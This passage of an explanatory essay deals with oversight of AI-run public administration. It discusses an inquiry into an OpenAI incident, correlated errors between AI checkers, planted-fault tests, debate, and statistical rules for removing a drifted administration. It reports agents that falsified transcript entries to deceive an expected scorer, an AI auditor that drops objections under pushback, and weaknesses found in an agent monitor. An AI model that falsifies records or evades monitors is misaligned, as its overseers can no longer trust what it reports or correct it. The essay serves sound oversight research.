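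The selection of transcripts mattered. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 that it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it added nearly 1,200 from agents that had used the main message board. Cotra said the investigators' view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

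The investigators tested whether the final set of transcripts was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although most transcripts lacked small parts. This resembles an auditor's completeness test, but the messages, like the transcripts, came from OpenAI, so the test couldn't reveal an agent missing from both.

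At least 96 transcripts, or over 7%, contained entries that the agents had falsified. The ones found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler cases. The agents wanted to deceive a scorer that they expected to read their transcripts, though OpenAI apparently never ran that check. An administration that expects an AI checker to read its files might have a similar reason to falsify them.

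Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were also hard to check. Some of its errors went unnoticed for a while, and it often accepted the agents' own view of their actions. Wijk called it "very credulous". The investigators never caught it lying, but they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but nobody could have read all the material in six days.

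Critics objected to the terms of the investigation. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the newspaper that it covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts", because it left out how the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also have intellectual property to protect. The investigators also could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, though METR wants that kind of access for such inquiries.

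In their defence, Wijk and colleagues note that they took no payment from OpenAI, although they used about $400,000 of free credits to run its model. The company invited them back twice and supplied more data when they asked. They admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from letting outsiders in influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

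The evidence was not independent at any stage. The agents wrote the records, OpenAI selected them, and an OpenAI model did much of the interpretation. The report is still valuable, particularly for the findings that embarrass OpenAI, which the company had no reason to invent. It is much weaker evidence that nothing worse happened.

### When two checkers miss the same faults

A *shared error* is a mistake that two checkers make together because they have the same origin, training or data. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of the benefits agency's wrongful denials. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If they have the same blind spots, both will miss up to 10%, and the second checker will add nothing. In general, the share that both miss is

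m² + ρm(1 − m),

where m is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means the misses are unrelated, and 1 means they always coincide. After the agency drifts, it makes 40,000 wrongful denials a year:

| Correlation | Share both miss | Wrongful denials both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 400 |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 1,800 |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 2,400 |
| 1 | 10% | 4,000 |

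Shared errors also make it harder to estimate how much the checkers have missed. If their misses are independent, the second checker finds 90% of the faults the first found and 90% of those the first missed. With a correlation of 0.56, it finds about 96% of the first group but only 40% of the second. An overseer who saw this overlap and assumed independence would estimate the number of wrongful denials that both missed at about 70, when it was really about 2,400.

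A correlation also averages over many kinds of fault. Two checkers could make largely unrelated arithmetic errors and still misread the rule on late documents in the same way every time, so that both would miss all 20,000 of those denials.

### How often current models are wrong together

Most measurements come from questions with known answers, so they are only a rough guide to how models would do as auditors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three models from different developers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right at least 91% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hard questions can also cause shared errors, but adjusting for difficulty, as measured by weaker models'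 errors, made almost no difference.

Nine judges can be worth little more than two. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. Independent judges would probably never all have been wrong on the same question. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, but people disagreed about many of the questions, so some of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

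More capable models may not solve the problem. They make fewer mistakes, but a second model becomes less likely to catch those that remain. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one test, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that as models improve, their mistakes become more similar.

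Kim and colleagues also had models mark each other's answers. A model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

People also make shared errors, but probably fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

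Running one model several times with different instructions is an even weaker check. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used eight set-ups of GPT-4o to sort about 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic. When all eight chose the same topic, human coders had chosen a different one about a fifth of the time, on 191 questions. Yorke also reviewed 37 British and EU documents on checking AI in public services and found that their reporting requirements do not consistently cover shared errors.

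### Choosing a different kind of checker

Using a checker from another developer gained almost nothing in the tests by Hossain and colleagues. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers, compared with 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, found no measurable benefit from mixing equally skilled models of different origins to detect planted faults in computer code. Another developer's model might still have been a better choice for the Hugging Face investigation, since it would have had no part in the incident.

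Weaker models' errors were much less like those of the leading models, with a correlation of only 0.07. The weaker models were wrong about 34% of the time but could still be useful as second checkers. If one checker misses 10% of faults and the other misses 34%, a correlation of 0.07 means that about 4.4% of faults would get past both. With two strong checkers that each miss 10% and have a correlation of 0.56, 6.0% would. However, a weak checker would also flag many sound decisions, and somebody would have to sort through them.

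An ordinary computer program would be even better for finding some faults. If an outside office received and date-stamped documents, a short program could list every claim the agency had refused for a missing document that the office had recorded as received. The programmer could misread the law, but probably not for the same reasons as a language model.

### Measuring what a checker misses

An overseer can test a checker by adding cases with known faults to the files it reads. Suppose an audit office adds 200 wrongful denials to the agency's real ones and the checker flags 170 of them. The checker's detection rate for such faults is then about 85%, give or take five percentage points. If the office gives the same cases to two checkers, it can measure their shared error by counting the cases both miss.

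The result applies only to faults like the planted ones. If all 200 involved miscalculated income and the checker caught 95%, the overseer might expect it to catch 38,000 of the 40,000 wrongful denials. If the checker also misread the rule on late documents, it would catch at most 19,000. Auditors could reduce this risk by copying some planted faults from tribunal rulings and upheld complaints, which may include mistakes they would not have thought of. They would also have to make planted cases hard to recognise as tests.

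The blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a small experiment with 150 cases, each with a known gap in the evidence. An AI auditor gave a first verdict, the system under audit usually replied, and the auditor then gave a final verdict. In 12% of cases, the auditor dropped its objection and approved the decision even though the reply contained no new evidence. It made no wrong approvals in the 25 cases without a reply. If its error rate there had also been 12%, the chance of that result would have been only about 4%. Reminding the auditor to stay independent reduced the rate of wrong approvals from 12% to 4%.

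Agencies usually get to comment on a draft audit, and their comments can correct mistakes, so banning replies could leave errors in the final version. The post suggests that an AI auditor should drop an objection only if the reply supplies the missing evidence or the auditor explains why that evidence was unnecessary.

Researchers can also try to defeat a checker. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

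### Human re-checks of a random sample

People can find a common fault by checking a random sample of files. Suppose an AI checker misreads the rule on late documents but catches every other wrongful refusal. It flags 20,000 of the agency's 320,000 refusals and clears the other 300,000, but 20,000 of those it clears, or one in 15, are wrongful. If people decided 300 of the cleared cases afresh, chosen at random, they would find about 20 wrongful refusals. Even 50 cases would give them a 97% chance of finding at least one. At two hours per case, 300 cases would take one person less than five months.

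Rare faults are much harder to find this way. If only one cleared refusal in 10,000 had a particular fault, people would have to re-check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. They would do better to use AI checkers to search for rare faults and their own sample to estimate how much those checkers miss. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify the mistakes that AI judges share. Yorke could identify the 191 disputed labels only because people had already classified the questions.

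As with any back-check, these people need evidence from outside the file and records they can understand, and they should not see the AI checker's conclusions first. Wijk and colleagues found spot checks difficult because the agents' messages made little sense without a lot of context. A benefits claim should be easier to follow, unless the systems that decide it are allowed to write their notes in their own jargon.

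### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed the method on the theory that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Experiments suggest that debate can help when the judge lacks information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue about a story in front of human judges who had not read it. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate also helped weaker AI judges when only the debaters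 could read the text, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information. Both experiments used models that are now well out of date.

Debate could help catch the late-documents mistake even if both debaters were copies of the model that decided the claims. A copy assigned to attack a refusal would have to look for grounds, and might notice what the law says about late documents. Khan's debaters could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. But even a genuine quotation from the agency's files could be false, and neither debater could show that from the files alone.

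## What evidence would be enough to decide on removal?

An overseer will rarely be certain that an administration has drifted. Waiting for certainty could leave a drifted administration in place for years, while acting on the first warning could destroy a sound one. How strong the evidence has to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### How likely does drift have to be?

Suppose that wrongly removing a sound administration costs R and keeping a drifted one costs D. R includes the disruption of moving the work, and any loss of quality if the replacement does it worse. D includes the harm to claimants until somebody next reviews the administration. If the probability of drift is p, removal has an expected cost of (1 − p)R and keeping has an expected cost of pD. Removal is therefore the better choice when

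p > R/(R + D).

If R is 4 and D is 6, the threshold is 0.4.

Suppose the overseer starts with a probability of 0.1 that the administration has drifted. The administration reports that all is well, but it would have sent the same report if it had drifted, so the probability stays at 0.1. Then independent evidence arrives that is ten times as likely under drift as without it. The odds of drift rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 0.53, and the overseer should remove the administration.

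Out of 100 administrations with evidence like this against them, about 47 would be sound. Removing all 100 would still do less harm (47 × 4 = 188) than keeping them all (53 × 6 = 318).

The same rule can be stated as a test of how strong the evidence is, as Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, does for various legal standards. The overseer should remove the administration if the evidence is likelier under drift by a factor of more than

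(R/D) × (1 − p)/p = (4/6) × 9 = 6,

where p is now the probability before the evidence arrived. People who disagree about that probability can use the formula to see whether their disagreement matters. Someone who started at 0.3 would need evidence only 1.6 times likelier under drift, and someone who started at 0.02 would need a factor of about 33.

A threshold of 0.4 is lower than the usual standard in civil courts, which requires a party to show that its case is more likely than not. In *Burden of Proof*, an earlier article, Kaplow suggests that the 50% standard appeals largely because the number is so obvious. He also notes that multiplying the costs on both sides by the same factor doesn't change the balance. If R were 40 and D were 60, the threshold would still be 0.4, though the overseer would have good reason to spend more on evidence.

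The threshold does change if only one of the losses rises. If a government dismisses the staff who could have taken the work back, and R grows from 4 to 24, the threshold becomes 0.8. An overseer who started with a 0.1 probability of drift would then need evidence 36 times more likely if the administration had drifted than if it had not. The administration would be much harder to remove, even though it was no better than before.

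### Deciding 390 cases again

The overseer can get evidence of this strength by drawing past decisions at random and asking outsiders to decide them again. Suppose the overseer wants to tell a wrongful-denial rate of 4% of all decisions from the normal 2%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting drift. The standard approximation, which NIST's *Sample sizes required* explains, gives

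n = [(1.645√(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842√(0.04 × 0.96)) / 0.02]² ≈ 390.

The multipliers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. NIST's rule of thumb is that the normal approximation needs an expected count of at least five, and here the expected count is 7.8 even without drift.

A sample of 390 decisions would contain about eight wrongful denials on average if the agency is sound, and about 16 if it has drifted. If the overseer fails any agency with 13 or more wrongful denials in the sample, a sound agency fails about 5% of the time and a drifted one 78%.

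But a failed test doesn't always justify removal. An agency that produces exactly 13 has only just failed, and that result is only 3.4 times likelier under drift. The overseer should use the count itself:

| Wrongful denials found in 390 decisions | How many times likelier under drift | Probability of drift, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 12 | 1.7 | 16% |
| 13 | 3.4 | 28% |
| 14 | 7.0 | 44% |
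| 16 | 29 | 77% |

With a threshold of 0.4, the overseer should remove the agency at 14 or more.

This evidence costs little compared with the mistakes it prevents. Without a sample, the overseer would keep the agency, at an expected loss of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 units. Using the sample with a cut-off of 14 reduces that to about 0.28. If each unit stood for $100 million, the sample would be worth about $32 million. American states already re-investigate denied unemployment claims, and their staff spend about 6.7 hours on each at $58 an hour, according to the Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program* (2024). At that rate, 390 cases would cost about $150,000, plus the time of the claimants and employers who answer questions.

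All of this assumes that the overseer knows 2% is normal. The American results suggest that a government has to measure its own error rate before it hands over the work, rather than guess it. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 9% and 19% of all unemployment denials over ten years were improper. In the invented benefits agency, the equivalent share of denials is 6.7% before drift and 12.5% after it, so by that standard many real agencies would seem to have drifted when they had not changed. Rates also vary between states. In 2023, 11% of denials for insufficient past earnings were improper nationally, compared with 26% in California and 35% in Georgia.

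### What could spoil the sample

The result is reliable only if the overseer, or a body the overseer trusts, draws the sample from a complete list of cases, and the people who re-decide those cases are competent and do not know the original reasoning.

The American unemployment programme meets some of these conditions. The federal Department of Labor gives states random numbers for choosing each week's cases, according to its *Supporting Statement B*. But the states' own staff investigate the cases. A similar arrangement for food stamps failed badly. States check about 50,000 cases a year and federal staff re-check about half of them, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Quality Control*. States could earn bonuses for low error rates and pay penalties for high ones. In 2015 the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that in all eight states it visited, consultants or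 review committees had found ways to explain errors away instead of reporting them.

The food-stamp agency objected that the auditors had examined fewer than 2% of the relevant cases, and the auditors replied that they had chosen those cases at random. The auditors also recommended that the agency consider having federal staff or a third party do the checking, without relying on the states' results. Data problems also kept a national error rate from being published for 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*.

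Even an honest sampler can miss drift if the list of cases is incomplete. If the benefits agency never registered 20,000 of the 40,000 claims it wrongly turned away, a random sample from its list would show a wrongful denial rate of about 2%, roughly half the true rate. The American unemployment samples cover only "formal, documented" denials, so they would miss someone who gave up after a system told her not to apply.

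Careless re-deciding makes an agency look worse than it is. Suppose the outsiders find every wrongful denial but also mistakenly object to 2% of the sound decisions. A sound agency with a true wrongful-denial rate of about 2% would then appear to have a rate of almost 4%. To reduce such mistakes, two people could decide each case separately, with a third settling disagreements.

The people who re-decide cases also need evidence from the claimant. In 2024, American investigators completed reviews of about 98% of sampled denials but did not interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of them, depending on the type of denial, according to the Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. The department considers records and employers sufficient sources in such cases. That assumption would be much riskier if an AI administration had written the records. Investigators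 also begin with the existing file, which may influence them. It would be better to collect the claimant's documents and reach a decision before opening the file.

### A minimum set of evidence

No single source covers all of these weaknesses. For the benefits agency, an overseer would need at least five:

| Evidence | Failure it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases that outsiders decide again | An internal quality check that repeats the agency's mistakes | About $390 a case at American rates |
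| An outcome that outsiders measure, such as hunger | Harm to people missing from the agency's list | An expensive survey, with results after a year or more |
| A complaints channel outside the administration | A fault that nobody thought to test for | Staff to investigate complaints, many of them unfounded |
| Records that a third party holds | False entries and later changes | An office to receive and date-stamp documents, and a risk to privacy |
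| A small human unit that decides a parallel sample | A change in applicants that hides or imitates drift, and the loss of people who can judge a claim | About eight full-time staff for 2,000 claims a year |

The human unit would receive new claims at random and decide them from the start, without the AI systems' notes. Random allocation would give the unit and the AI systems the same mix of applicants. If the systems' refusals rose from 30% to 32% of claims while the unit's stayed at 30%, a change in applicants could not explain the gap. With 2,000 claims, the unit would have about a 60% chance of detecting a gap this large in a year. Its staff could also re-decide cases, and having them would limit the rise in R.

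The importance of each of the five sources depends on the function. A hunger survey provides little evidence about one benefits agency, but holes dug in the road might be enough to decide on removal for a road agency.

Sources that agree can be much stronger evidence together than separately. Suppose the sample contains 14 wrongful denials, which is seven times as likely under drift as without it, and upheld complaints have risen by an amount that is three times as likely under drift. If the two findings are independent, together they are 21 times as likely under drift, and they raise the probability of drift from 0.1 to 0.7. An overseer can't multiply the figures if the sources could share an error, for example because the same AI model processed both.

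Sources can also disagree. If the sample looks normal while complaints to the outside body double, the list of claims may be incomplete. The overseer should then look for missing claims before trusting the sample.

### Who should have to prove what?

A government could leave the administration in place until the overseer proves drift. Or it could require the administration to prove its fitness at fixed intervals, perhaps every three years, and remove it if it fails.

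In the sample of 390, if the overseer has to prove drift at the usual 5% standard, the administration is removed at 13 or more wrongful denials. If the administration has to rule out a 4% rate at the same standard, it is removed at 10 or more. With 10, 11 or 12, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

| Who has to prove its case | Chance of removing a sound agency | Chance of keeping a drifted one |
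|---|---|---|
| The overseer | 5% | 22% |
| The administration | 26% | 5% |

Supporters of fixed reviews can argue that inconclusive evidence should count against the administration because it controls most of the evidence. Yorke similarly wants to require public bodies to justify their reliance on AI-produced evidence. Fixed reviews would also guarantee that somebody measured the administration's performance even without a scandal.

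However, an administration that had to prove its fitness would probably want to choose the test. In Yorke's experiment, counting only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed raised one set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers had changed. Repeated reviews also make a sound administration more likely to fail at least once. If its risk of failing each review is 5%, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten. And if nobody else could do the work, ministers might pass the administration whatever the result.

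The burden of proof should probably depend on how likely drift already is. If the probability of drift is 0.1, making the administration prove its fitness has an expected loss of about 0.96, compared with 0.32 for making the overseer prove drift and 0.6 for never testing. If the probability is 0.5, perhaps because a new AI model has replaced the old one, putting the burden on the administration becomes slightly better than putting it on the overseer, with an expected loss of 0.66 compared with 0.75.

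A larger sample would remove much of the dispute. Testing about 760 cases would let the overseer limit the chance of each error to 5%, and would cost around $300,000 at American rates. It would make sense for an outside body to run a test of that size at fixed intervals and after every major update. The administration would have to provide access, and the overseer would apply the threshold to the result.

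### If the administration blocks access

An administration might deliver files late or in an unreadable form, or its supplier might claim the logs are trade secrets. Should any of these be enough to remove it?

Obstruction can be evidence of drift. If a sound administration would block access in 2% of reviews and a drifted one in 20%, obstruction would raise the probability of drift from 0.1 to 0.53. But this reasoning, like the inference from silence, works only if a drifted administration knows it has something to hide. An administration that had honestly misread the rule on late documents would open its files as readily as a sound one, so its cooperation would not be evidence that it was sound.

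A better argument for removing an administration that blocks access doesn't depend on guessing at its motives. If the overseer responded only with more requests, an administration whose files would get it removed could always gain time by refusing. It would have no reason to refuse if it expected to be removed for that too. The overseer also can't supervise an administration whose work nobody can inspect, whether or not it has drifted.

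Automatic removal would be too harsh, though. Some files go missing for ordinary reasons. About 2% of the American sample of denied claims was still incomplete at the reporting deadline. At that rate, about eight cases in 390 would be incomplete. If the overseer counted each one as a wrongful denial, a sound agency with eight real wrongful denials would seem to have 16, and the apparent probability of drift would rise from 1% to 77%. Access can also raise real legal questions, as in the FBI's long dispute with the Justice Department's inspector general. And some of the obstruction may come from a minister or a supplier, and removing the AI systems would not punish them.

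A court or an audit office could therefore decide whether the administration was able to provide the access and legally required to. If it was, and still refused access after a short deadline, the overseer could remove it without proving drift. The deadline should be short because a drifted agency would wrongly refuse about 385 extra people every week.

### An overseer who acts in bad faith

An overseer might also want to remove an administration because it is following the law. Suppose a minister orders the benefits agency to reject claims from a town that voted for the opposition, and the AI systems refuse the order. The minister could call this drift, although the order was unlawful. The people who re-decide cases should therefore apply the law, not the minister's current wishes.

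Elected governments may have legitimate reasons to take the work back from a sound administration, such as a change of policy, and they can defend that decision openly. Falsely claiming that the administration has drifted is more dangerous, because it lets a government avoid that debate by presenting its decision as based on evidence.

An overseer could produce such a claim without falsifying anything. It could repeat the test privately and publish only a failure. A sound agency has a 5% chance of failing on a single sample, but a 64% chance of failing on at least one of 20. The overseer could also use a broad definition of error to report a high rate truthfully. In California, 97% of denials for insufficient earnings in 2023 contained an error of some kind, according to O'Rourke, but only 26% were improper. Most of the errors were procedural and did not change the outcome.

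Overseers can also pressure the people who do the checking. Caputo notes that in 2026 the American government reclassified some career officials so that it could dismiss them at will. Officials in such posts might hesitate to report that an AI-run administration was sound if their minister wanted it removed.

The best protection is to fix the rules before anyone knows the result. The law could specify the sample size, what counts as a wrongful denial, and how many wrongful denials would justify removal. An outside body could generate the random numbers, register every sample before re-deciding began, and publish all the results. The administration, its supplier or affected claimants could ask a court to check that the overseer had followed the rules. Court review would delay some justified removals, so the court would need a deadline.

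The same rules would help against an overseer who wanted to keep a drifted administration, perhaps because it favoured the overseer's supporters, but only if someone else, such as the audit office or a minority in the legislature, could order a sample. None of this would stop a government that also controlled the courts and the auditors. But if outsiders held copies of the re-decided cases, voters and later governments could still find out whether the stated grounds for the decision were true.
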